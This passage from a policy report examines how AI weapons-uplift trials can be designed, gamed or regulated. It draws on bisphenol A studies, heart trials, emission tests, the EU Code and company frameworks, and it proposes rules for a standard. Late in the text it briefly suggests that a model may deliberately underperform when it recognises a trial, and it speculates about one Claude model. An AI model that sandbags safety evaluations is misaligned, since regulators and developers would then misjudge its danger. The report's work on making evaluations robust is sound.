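The rat study had no positive control, which led an expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program to say that researchers should choose animals based on their responsiveness to positive controls, "not on convenience and familiarity". Two other industry-funded studies, in mice, did include a positive control, the synthetic oestrogen DES, but it had no effect on any outcome. Myers and colleagues say that neither article acknowledged this. In 2007, another government panel concluded that the experiments had failed and did not use them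 in its assessment. This is probably the best precedent for uplift trials, because official reviewers discarded null results that suited the sponsors.

In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009), Tyl replies that vom Saal himself had recommended the dose of DES, and that nobody had managed to replicate the low-dose effect on which he based the recommendation. The control may therefore have failed because DES never worked at that dose, not because the mice were insensitive. A positive control is informative only if there is good evidence that it works, and both sides need to accept it before the experiment starts.

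The strength of a positive control matters too. Tyl's later study in mice used one that did work, the natural hormone oestradiol, but Myers and colleagues object that the dose was around 100 micrograms per kilogram a day or more. They estimate that bisphenol A is about 1,000 times weaker than oestradiol in this kind of test, so a laboratory that needs 100 micrograms of the hormone to see an effect would need about 100 milligrams of bisphenol A, far more than people consume. Tyl answers that the mice ate the hormone in their feed, which requires a higher dose than other methods, and that her earlier work had detected an effect on the uterus at a tenth of the concentration.

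Whoever is right about the mice, detecting a very strong positive control shows only that a test can detect very strong effects. For example, if an uplift trial detects the effect of an AI that multiplies success rates by five, that does not show the trial could detect a doubling.

### Why laboratory standards didn't settle the dispute

The disputed industry-funded studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of official rules on how laboratories run and document safety tests. Myers and colleagues trace the rules to a fraud scandal in the 1970s, when US investigators found serious misconduct at private testing laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the first version in 1978. The worst case of misconduct was at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest such laboratories. The US environmental regulator told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests the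 laboratory had run, and in 1983 a court convicted three of the laboratory's staff of doctoring data.

The rules therefore cover what a fraud investigator would check, such as written procedures, calibrated equipment, animal care and complete raw records. According to Myers and colleagues, the rules don't address whether a study is well designed or its measurements are sensitive. A laboratory can comply fully while using an animal that doesn't respond to the substance being tested. An uplift trial could similarly have perfect records and honest staff but use a task that nobody can finish.

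Five trade bodies, including the American Chemistry Council, defended the rules in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They point out that regulators can audit every record of a compliant study and reanalyse its data, while journal reviewers normally see only a summary. They think this justifies giving compliant studies more weight, though they agree that compliance should not be the only criterion. Myers and colleagues would keep the rules for industry-funded studies, so the two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Good records make a study easier to trust without improving its ability to detect harm.

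Tyl also defends the industry-funded studies on their merits, and several of her points are strong.

- Her studies had about 30 animals of each sex per group, while vom Saal's original finding on prostates came from groups of six or seven males.
- The same supplier's rats had responded to oestradiol in her laboratory in a separate study. She adds that official test designs don't require a positive control each time, because other laboratories have already validated them.
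- Many academic studies injected or implanted the chemical. When animals swallow it, the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% before it reaches the general circulation.
- A study funded by the Japanese health ministry also found no effects in rats at low doses, so not every null result came from industry money.

The second point is weak because a test that worked in the past can fail in a later experiment if conditions such as the animals' feed have changed. The case for each trial including its own positive control is even stronger for uplift trials, because their participants, tasks and models are usually new.

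European and US food regulators sided mainly with the large studies. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* argues that the regulators' guidelines limited them to a few compliant studies and excluded nearly 1,000 others. Regulators also objected to how some studies were done. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* examined eight academic studies that the FDA had assessed between 2009 and 2013. The agency had dismissed seven of them for faults such as unclear methods, fewer than three doses or fewer than ten replicates.

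US agencies later tried to combine the two traditions in a programme called CLARITY-BPA, which linked academic experiments to a standard safety test. The plan, described in *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, is sensible because it makes it harder for either side to dismiss the other's results on the grounds that it used the wrong animals, but it hasn't ended the argument. Since 2006, official bodies have proposed five safe-intake values that differ by a factor of up to 250,000, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. That analysis, by a commission of the German Research Foundation, criticises the European food authority's 2023 value because it is based on a change in mouse immune cells whose importance for health is unclear. So regulators can also go wrong by treating a very sensitive measurement as proof of harm.

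### Registration and the decline of positive heart trials

Registration is better supported by evidence than most remedies. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, but all of the later ones had.

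| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Among the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant positive result on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin also found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the fall. Industry provided money or drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those had null results. Industry support evidently doesn't guarantee a favourable result when a public institute oversees the trial and the main outcome is fixed in advance.

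But this is a comparison of two periods, not an experiment. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new drug to add. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause. The 8% figure also isn't typical of large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, had a significant main result in favour of the treatment.

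Registration seems to have removed the positive results that researchers could once have picked from a long list, as a drug regulator would want. In an uplift trial, however, a developer that wants a null result could still register an outcome that is unlikely to show uplift. The heart trials show how often a trial's main outcome and its other measures can differ.

### Car emission tests and the tolerances around a fixed procedure

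Regulators can limit sponsors' freedom by prescribing the test procedure, but sponsors can still exploit any tolerances that remain. In the European Union's old laboratory test for cars, the New European Driving Cycle, every car followed the same speed profile on rollers for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers could still choose a favourable temperature within the permitted range, start with a fully charged battery and measure the car's rolling resistance under ideal conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars on the road emitted less than 10% more carbon dioxide than their official figures in 2001, but about 40% more by 2015.

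The tolerances were legal, so this was mostly different from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company had committed fraud by installing software that detected the test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during it. The advantage from each tolerance could be small, but the advantages multiply. If six design choices in an uplift trial each lowered the measured ratio by 10%, a true uplift of 2.5 would appear as 1.3 (2.5 × 0.9⁶), though no single choice would look suspicious.

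From 2017, the EU phased in a replacement laboratory test that is longer and faster, has tighter tolerances and takes account of optional equipment. It also added a test on public roads, which uses portable instruments to measure pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Traffic and weather vary on the road, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to one known drive. But the road test at first allowed new cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times.

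The new procedure narrowed the gap but did not close it. Using data from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new laboratory test. The meters are perhaps the more important reform, because they let regulators see when test results no longer match what happens on the road. Uplift trials have no equivalent, since nobody can measure how much a model helps real attackers until the harm is done.

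### Where the comparison with uplift trials breaks down

These cases suggest that results often favor the sponsor without anyone committing fraud. They can't show how often this happens in uplift trials, partly because there are so few uplift trials. In the 2012 Cochrane review, 50% of independent trials and 66% of sponsored ones had positive results. To detect a difference that large with 80% power, researchers would need about 145 trials of each kind. Paskov and colleagues identified 16 studies through their interviews, across several fields. A gap as extreme as the one between industry-funded and independent studies of bisphenol A could show up in ten trials, but only if the trials were similar enough to compare.

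Mistakes in uplift trials are harder to correct because the models change. A laboratory can buy bisphenol A today and repeat an experiment from the 1990s, and antipsychotics stay on the market long enough for others to test them at better doses. But an AI developer may withdraw a model before outsiders can organise a second trial. Independent teams can test a released model as ordinary users, but they need the developer's help to test it with its safeguards off. Results for different models can't simply be pooled, because a difference between a developer's trial and an independent one might come from the model rather than the sponsor.

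Secrecy is the hardest difference between AI and these industries to overcome. Critics could challenge the bisphenol A studies because the published articles reported the strain of rat, the feed and the dose of the positive control. Heres and colleagues could question the doses of risperidone because the trial reports included them. An AI developer may have sound security reasons for withholding the task, the scoring criteria and the points at which the model helped, but an outsider would need those details to recognise a test that could never have detected uplift.

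## What current rules and reporting standards require

No law or code in force in the European Union or California requires developers to run uplift trials. If a developer chooses to run one, the existing rules specify very little about its design. They mostly require the developer to meet general quality standards, describe what it did, or follow a framework it wrote itself.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

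The most detailed requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, although the drafters write that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this presumption a strong incentive to sign. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could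 begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations that suit the model and the risk. Samwald and colleagues list human uplift studies as one example, alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse or break a model). A developer that uses only the other methods can still comply. This could change without an amendment to the Code. If experts came to agree that uplift trials are the best way to measure weapons risk, regulators could argue that an assessment without one is no longer state of the art.

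A developer that runs a trial must make it scientifically rigorous. The result must be sound for the people and conditions tested (internal validity), be informative about the world outside the trial (external validity), and be reproducible by others. A trial whose control group secretly used AI would fail the first requirement, and a one-day trial of an attack that takes months would probably fail the second. But the rules on evaluation set no minimum number of participants, time limit or pass mark, so someone at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, has to judge each case.

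The Code also has rules on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Signatories must be at least as skilled at this as the attackers in their risk scenarios. The Code's examples are technical, such as more computing time, better tools or better prompts, but in an uplift trial the participants do the eliciting. A developer would seem to break this rule if it tested people who can barely use a chatbot when the attacker in its scenario has practised for months. It can avoid this by writing a scenario with a less skilled attacker.

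Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' model reports with this part of the Code. It records measures including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests and repeated attempts at the same weapons question. These measures help show what a model can do alone, but not whether trial participants knew how to use it.

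The Code comes closest to specifying part of a trial's design in its rules on safeguards. Evaluation teams must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. These rules make it hard for a developer to test a model only with its filters on and then conclude that the model needs no filters. They still don't require the developer to give trial participants the unfiltered version, because the developer could use benchmarks to estimate the risk from the fully elicited model.

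In the Code, Samwald and colleagues write that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This is the time for the evaluation team to design, debug, run and analyse a test, not a minimum trial length, so participants could have as little as an afternoon. Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, twice the suggested minimum. The Code allows long trials because teams are supposed to get more time for newer methods, but a developer that treats 20 days as the norm will have time only for short ones.

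Each developer also writes its own decision rule. The developer must define levels of risk in terms of what the model can do, make them measurable, include at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and justify its choices. It must then add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. If a developer set the limit at a doubling and a small trial found a ratio of 1.8, then with a reasonable margin it would act as if the model had crossed the limit. The developer chooses the size of the margin, though the AI Office can challenge its reasons.

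A developer may skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and must have no known differences or new risk scenarios that would materially increase the risk. This avoids evaluations that would produce no new information, but a model can become more useful to novices without scoring higher on benchmarks, for example by explaining things better.

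The developer may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Once the developer has completed the new model's assessment, that model can apparently serve as the reference for the next model. Small increases could then add up to a large one, as in trials where the control group always has the previous model. Regulators could object by citing the condition that there be no other reasonable grounds for concern, but they would have to notice the cumulative increase.

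### What the AI Office sees

The Code is much stricter about disclosure to the AI Office than about trial design. The developer must describe how it ran each relevant evaluation, which tasks it set, how it scored them and how it elicited the model. It must hand over all results that matter for understanding the risk, redacting only what national security law requires. It must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular method. If a developer ended a trial after one day because a pilot had shown uplift on the third day, a regulator could ask for the records of that decision.

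The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal a model that refuses every request, but little else. Amazon's uplift study produced 6,829 conversations, and five would be less than 0.1 per cent of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would usually need to for an uplift trial.

The Code requires a developer to update its report when something materially undermines the external validity of its evaluations, and normally every six months for its most capable models. A 2025 trial that no longer provides much evidence about a 2026 model should therefore prompt new work, although not necessarily a new trial.

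Once a model is on the market, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It may not train models on their test runs without their permission. This ban would stop a developer from using an outside team's conversations to fit its model to the next trial, but it doesn't mention trials the developer runs itself.

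### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not require uplift trials or set rules for running them.

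This approach holds developers to their own frameworks. A company could be fined up to $1 million for running a trial with 20 participants after promising 200, but it can run any kind of trial if its framework promises nothing about them. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might take a legal risk by presenting a very small trial's null result as proof of safety. It could avoid that risk by describing the trial accurately, and could still rely on the result.

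New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests, and those records would have covered nearly every design parameter. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Neither version made uplift trials compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which start in 2028. Auditors can check a company's records against its promises, but they will have little basis for assessing the length or size of its trials if the company never promised a minimum.

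### Company frameworks and system cards

The companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, describe dangerous capabilities in words and leave the design of any trial to staff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was slightly more specific. It defined "High" biological capability as meaningful help to novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed as new models are released, but it is hard to give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

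Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a threshold for models that help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A trial can measure a success rate, but to calculate expected harm, staff must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many each attack would hurt. None of the three companies attached a minimum number of participants, a time limit or a significance test to these thresholds.

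System cards show how much the current requirements leave to judgement. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that its chemical trial had ten participants and describes the comparison. But there is no fixed formula for weighing the trial, so readers can't tell what result would have changed the verdict. Amazon's researchers published numerical criteria for their study, so outsiders can see which are weak.

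Anthropic also set numerical thresholds for its small planning trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It said that an uplift ratio of about 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The trial found a ratio of 2.53, but with so few participants, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass and applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

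### When safeguards come before the verdict

Applying safeguards as a precaution removes much of the compliance pressure from a trial. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Once a company has paid for the classifiers and switched them on, a null result saves it nothing, so it can run a sensitive trial and publish whatever it finds.

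A developer can also decide not to run an uplift trial. Trials are expensive, and if the result would no longer decide whether safeguards are needed, a busy safety team may prefer to spend the money on the safeguards themselves. That is often the right choice for the model in question, but it means nobody learns how large the uplift is, which matters for deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Filters that stop nine out of ten dangerous requests may be good enough if the model adds little to what a search engine provides, but not if it makes attackers five times as likely to succeed.

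The pressure on trial design also shifts to the next threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so another null result on help for people with basic training would change little. It now matters more whether the model crosses CB-2, where the company would face further obligations and where its evidence comes from very few specialists. Trials at the lower threshold can matter again if the safeguards annoy customers, because a developer may then want a null result to justify removing them.

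Developers that let anyone download their models can't use this solution in the same way. They can train a model to refuse, but users can often train the refusals away, and the developer can't keep a filter running on someone else's computer. The realistic precaution is to withhold the model. These developers therefore still benefit from a trial that supports release, and a mistaken null result is much harder to correct once the model is out.

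### Reporting a choice and restricting it

The voluntary standards are more detailed than the laws, but most of them concern what a developer should report. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, each scored as one point, half a point or none. Among other things, developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when they set those scores. They should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

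The criteria measure how well a developer reports a test, and McCaslin and colleagues state that they are not grading the evaluations themselves. A developer could therefore get full marks for describing a poor benchmark very well.

STREAM's advice on uplift trials is provisional and appears in an appendix. Developers should report how they chose and designed the task, whom they recruited, what the study had enough participants to detect, and how they dealt with participants who broke the rules. They should also disclose participants' AI experience and training, the models and tools they used, and whether safeguards were on. Some of the advice concerns design, such as training both groups. If only the AI group gets training, the trainers might also teach that group some biology, which would exaggerate the uplift.

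The appendix doesn't specifically call for developers to report the participants' time limit. The limit presumably counts as part of the task's design, about which developers should disclose as much as they safely can. For human benchmark scores, STREAM's reporting template does call for the time allowed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, presented at a workshop in Seoul in 2026, contains 33 guidelines that restrict more of the design. Under these guidelines, researchers should name one main outcome in advance, keep the scoring criteria fixed, and report both versions if the criteria have to change. They should measure participants' AI skills before random assignment and use a pilot to look for floor and ceiling effects. They should disclose any support from the company whose AI they are testing and say who had authority over the design, analysis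 and publication.

The rule on sample size is the most demanding. Researchers with no better estimate should plan to detect an average difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at the strict 0.005 threshold. With 80% power and a two-sided test, they would need about 170 to 300 people per group. Active Site had 77 in its larger group. The strict threshold would also favour a sponsor that wants a null result. Researchers who expect little or no effect should consider a test designed to show that any effect is small, which would suit safety trials much better.

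Some of the 33 guidelines would be dangerous to follow in a weapons-related trial, such as putting study materials, AI prompts and participants' data in public repositories, or offering the control group access to the AI afterwards. Both are fair and sensible in a study of office work. The guidelines are presented as a starting point for a standard, and nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. None of them sets a minimum length for a trial.

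The US standards institute NIST published more general draft guidance on misuse risk in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk and document what they did. It doesn't specify a design for uplift trials.

The table compares the Code's evaluation rules, which apply to signatories, with the two voluntary standards that cover uplift trials in most detail.

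| Design parameter | EU Code | STREAM's provisional advice | The 33 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Give evaluators the least restricted version | Report models, tools and safeguards | Keep the version fixed |
| Participants | Match relevant attackers' skill in elicitation | Report who took part and how they were recruited | Define and justify the population |
| Control group | No particular comparison | Report steps against rule-breaking | Specify and justify the comparison |
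| Time for participants | No minimum | No separate item | No minimum |
| Sample size | General duty of rigour | Report what the study could detect | Calculate it at the 0.005 threshold |
| Scoring | Describe it to the AI Office | Explain the choice of measures | Name one main outcome in advance |
| Decision rule | Developer sets and justifies it | No separate item | Set a meaningful effect size in advance |

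For a developer under pressure to meet a safety requirement, having to report a design choice is very different from having that choice restricted. By the approximation used earlier, if a trial has 50 people per group and 6.6% of the control group succeed, a one-sided 5% test would miss a doubling of that rate about 70% of the time, and a two-sided test about 80% of the time. If the trial finds no significant difference, a reporting rule lets the developer release the model without safeguards, provided it publishes the group size and admits that the trial would probably have missed a doubling. Under a rule requiring 80% power, the same result wouldn't count.

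Reporting still helps when readers can act on what it reveals. The AI Office can reject an assessment that isn't rigorous, and journalists and rival researchers can embarrass a company that relies on a weak trial. But if readers have no power and the sponsor doesn't care about criticism, an honest report won't stop the sponsor from using a convenient result. Restrictions on trial design also have a drawback, because a minimum that makes sense for a trial of students could make a trial of rare specialists impossible.

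### Secrecy and who can check

Outsiders often don't get even an honest report. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model reports leave unclear both the time limit and the kind of task participants did: "Was it a multiple choice exam? An intensive planning exercise?" Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, although the researchers had approached the industry several times. They think the likely reason is limits on what employees may disclose, not a lack of interest.

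Another interviewee suggested that outside researchers who run trials with a developer can protect themselves with a contract that guarantees their right to publish. Paskov and colleagues point out that getting this guarantee depends on bargaining power. A team that needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model has little bargaining power.

There are good security reasons to withhold some details. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a published account could help people misuse a model, either by giving them information or by drawing their attention to a possibility they hadn't considered. For example, a full transcript might show an attacker which questions to ask, and a detailed scoring guide for an attack plan could show them how to improve one.

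These reasons apply much more to some design parameters than to others. The exact task, the scoring criteria and the steps where the model helped most can be sensitive. But an attacker would probably not benefit from knowing that a trial had 40 participants, lasted two days, gave the control group a search engine and used a 5% significance threshold. A developer that omits those facts is probably protecting its commercial interests or its reputation, or hasn't thought to include them.

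McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. Similarly, in the EU, the AI Office gets a nearly complete report and the public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove security and commercial secrets. In California, a developer may redact its published documents for similar reasons, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

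Private checking is a reasonable compromise, but it depends heavily on the checker's expertise. The checker needs to understand weapons, AI and experiments on people to recognise a trial that could never have found uplift. The Code requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk and experience in evaluating models, but a benchmark specialist could meet both conditions without having run a trial with human participants.

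## Design parameters a standard would need to fix

A standard could make an outside checker's job easier by fixing the design choices that most affect a trial's result, so that the developer can't choose a weak design. The table below gives a rule for each. "Down" means that the choice can shrink the measured uplift, which usually suits a sponsor under pressure to comply. The last column gives the published proposal behind each rule, or marks the rule as an inference from the evidence on that parameter.

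| Parameter | How it can move the result | Rule | Who sets the value | Freedom that remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Down, if they know too little to use the help or too much to need it | Recruit the people whom the threshold describes | Regulator | Which eligible people volunteer | *Principles and Guidelines* |
| Skill with AI | Down, if they barely know how to use a chatbot | Train everyone, then admit only those who pass a skills test, before random assignment | Standards body | Quality of the teaching | Paskov and colleagues |
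| Use of the AI | Down, if many in the AI group ignore it | Log use, and define in advance what counts as using it | Team running the trial | How well people use it | *Principles and Guidelines* |
| Control tools | Down, if the control group has another AI | Always include a group without AI, and take the verdict from that comparison | Regulator | Which websites stay open | Inference |
| Model version | Down, if it is a weaker variant or changes midway | Test the strongest variant planned for release, and freeze it | Developer names it, regulator confirms | Software added later | Freezing: Paskov and colleagues. Strongest variant: inference |
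| Safeguards | Down, if they are on | Switch them off in any trial that decides whether the model needs them | Regulator | Refusals left over from training | Inference, going further than the EU Code |
| Tasks | Down, if the AI doesn't help with them or the developer has prepared for them | Draw them from an undisclosed pool after the model is frozen | Outside task body | What the pool leaves out | Shared tasks: Paskov and colleagues. Secret draw: inference |
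| Outcome and pass mark | Either way | One main outcome, with a pass mark that 10–40% of people without AI reach in a pilot | Outside task body | An unrepresentative pilot | One outcome: *Principles and Guidelines*. Range: inference |
| Scoring | Either way, if graders can guess the groups | Use graders who don't know the groups and who agree closely with one another | Team running the trial | Wording of the instructions | *Principles and Guidelines* |
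| Time | Either way | Set the limit from an outside pilot, and report successes day by day | Outside task body | What would happen after the last day | Inference |
| Sample size | Down, if it is small | Recruit enough people for an 80% chance of ruling out the uplift limit if the AI has no effect | Formula in the standard | The guess at the control group's success rate | Power calculation: *Principles and Guidelines*. Target: inference |
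| Decision rule | Down, if a null result counts as a pass | Pass only if the whole confidence interval is below the limit | Regulator | Where to put the limit | Test for small effects: *Principles and Guidelines*. Verdict: inference |

The range for the pass mark is a compromise between tasks so easy that the success rate cannot double and tasks so hard that the trial would have to be very large. By the formula used earlier, ruling out a doubling takes about 232 people per group when 10% of the control group succeeds. A standards body could reasonably choose a slightly different range.

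Even a rule that the control group must not use AI leaves room for choice, because the standard still has to define what resources the group can use. Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", and McCaslin and colleagues warn that such a group still has "many degrees of freedom".

The decision rule matters most when a result is close to the limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits across companies, reports that participants in Anthropic's expert trials scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The pre-registered threshold was 2. Opus 4.5 would pass by 0.03 under a rule that compares only the estimate with the threshold. It could not pass under the rule in the table, because the interval around 1.97 extends beyond 2 in a trial of any realistic size. Anthropic kept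 the model at CB-1 but called the case against CB-2 "less clear".

### Registering every trial before it starts

Even with every parameter fixed, a sponsor could run the trial several times and report only the result it likes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, proposes that funders make pre-registration a condition of their grants and that government AI safety institutes keep secure registries of evaluation results. Both measures would help, but a grant condition doesn't bind a developer that pays for its own trials. And if a registry contains only results, a sponsor can abandon a trial that is going badly without leaving a record.

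A stronger rule, inferred from these gaps, would require the sponsor to register every trial, including pilots, before recruiting anyone. The sponsor would also have to report how each trial ended, even if it could report only that the team stopped after six days, and why. The public part of each entry could give the date, model, group sizes and time limit, while a sealed part held the task and scoring criteria.

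Ethics boards could help enforce registration, since they normally review experiments on people and could refuse to approve a trial without a registry number. A developer could still test its model informally on its own staff. Those results could not count toward a pass, but the developer could use them to choose tasks where the model helps little, which is one reason to have someone else choose the tasks.

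### Tasks from an undisclosed pool

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that shared tasks would bring "huge economies of scale" and suggested that a consortium of organisations contribute them. To stop developers from training their models on the shared tasks, an outside body could keep the tasks secret and choose which ones to use only after the developer has frozen the model. It could choose them using a public random number, so that nobody could accuse it of favouring or harming a particular company.

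Suppose the pool has 40 tasks and a developer has learned about 4 of them. If the outside body draws two at random, there is a 19% chance that the developer knows at least one, but less than a 1% chance that it knows both. If the model had to pass on both tasks, the developer would therefore gain little from training it on the leaked ones. However, each trial would need more participants to produce a precise result for each task. The body would also have to retire every task after use, since hundreds of participants would know it.

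*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial. Unfamiliar tasks may also help with this newer problem, because a model that has never seen a task or its scoring guide has fewer clues that it is being tested. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. This dip might reflect recognition of the trial rather than a real loss of ability, but that is only a conjecture, and chance could explain a small dip just as well.

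### Assignment and scoring outside the sponsor's control

Active Site's trial shows how a team can make random assignment checkable. Before the draw, the team publicly registered the exact times at which it would take random numbers from the US standards institute's public source. It also published the program that turned the numbers into groups. An independent statistician loaded the assignment list straight into the trial's database, where the study staff couldn't see it. Hong and colleagues also had three people who didn't know the group assignments decide, as a committee, who had attended enough sessions to count as a regular attender.

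This procedure requires few resources, and a standard could adopt nearly all of it. However, the procedure can't keep developers out of the trial's design. Hong and colleagues thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the study's design and operations. Involving them was sensible for a research project because they know the models well. In a trial that decides whether a developer must add safeguards, the developer could instead send written comments, which the team running the trial would publish with its replies.

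*Principles and Guidelines* describes four levels of openness that could structure the checking.

- Researchers disclose what they did.
- They share their data, materials and code.
- An independent party confirms that the pre-registration is complete and that the code produces the reported results.
- Other teams rerun the analysis, try different analyses of the same data, and repeat the study with new participants.

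Independent confirmation seems the right minimum for a binding verdict, and a regulator could provide it without making a dangerous task public. Repeating every study would be better, but it would often be too slow.

### A positive control for uplift trials

A trial can follow all of these rules and still be unable to detect uplift. Researchers could check for this by adding a third group that gets help already known to work. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* requires such a group, and Active Site's trial didn't have one. Few of its participants completed the core sequence, and without a third group, nobody could tell whether better help would have raised that number in the time available.

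For a harmless laboratory task, one group could get a tested step-by-step guide. If that group does no better than the control group, the task is probably too hard or the time too short. The group could instead get an AI that has already produced uplift on similar work, which would also test whether participants can use a chatbot. Researchers would have to match the strength of the help to the uplift limit, so if the limit is a doubling of the success rate, the help should roughly double it.

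Suppose 10% of a control group of 232 people succeed, and an aid doubles that rate in a third group of 155 people, the positive control. The trial would have about an 84% chance of detecting the difference. If it failed to, the verdict would be inconclusive, so a sponsor that wants to pass would need a sensitive trial, whereas its usual incentive is the opposite. Some sound trials would fail this check by chance. With an 80% chance of ruling out that the model doubles the success rate and an 84% chance that the positive control works, a harmless model would pass only about two times in three. Larger groups would improve its odds.

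### What happens after an inconclusive result

Under the strictest version of the rule, the safeguards stay on after an inconclusive verdict until a later trial shows that any uplift is below the limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* favours graduated oversight, for example a compulsory review when uplift exceeds a set ratio. A regulator could extend that idea to inconclusive results by allowing limited release to vetted customers when the estimate is well below the limit but the interval is too wide to rule out uplift above it.

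The developer should be able to add participants or run a second trial, provided it combines the new data with the old. Each additional analysis increases the chance of an undeserved pass, so the registry entry would have to state how many analyses the team may run and divide the 5% error allowance among them.

### Two designs for the same model

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a trial finds statistically significant uplift in a one-sided 5% test. In this hypothetical case, nobody knows the following facts about the model and the task.

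- With ten days and only the internet, 10% of people succeed.
- The new model without safeguards adds 20 percentage points for trained users, and last year's model adds 6.
- Untrained users get half the benefit of either model.
- Safeguards remove 40% of the new model's benefit.
- A two-day limit halves every success rate.

One team chooses a quick design. It recruits 60 people per group, gives them two days and no training, leaves the model's safeguards on, and lets the control group use last year's model. The team can defend each choice. Most customers have had no training, they will get the model with its safeguards, and they already have last year's model. The success rate is 6.5% in the control group and 8% in the AI group. The trial has a 91% chance of finding no significant uplift, which would let the developer pass.

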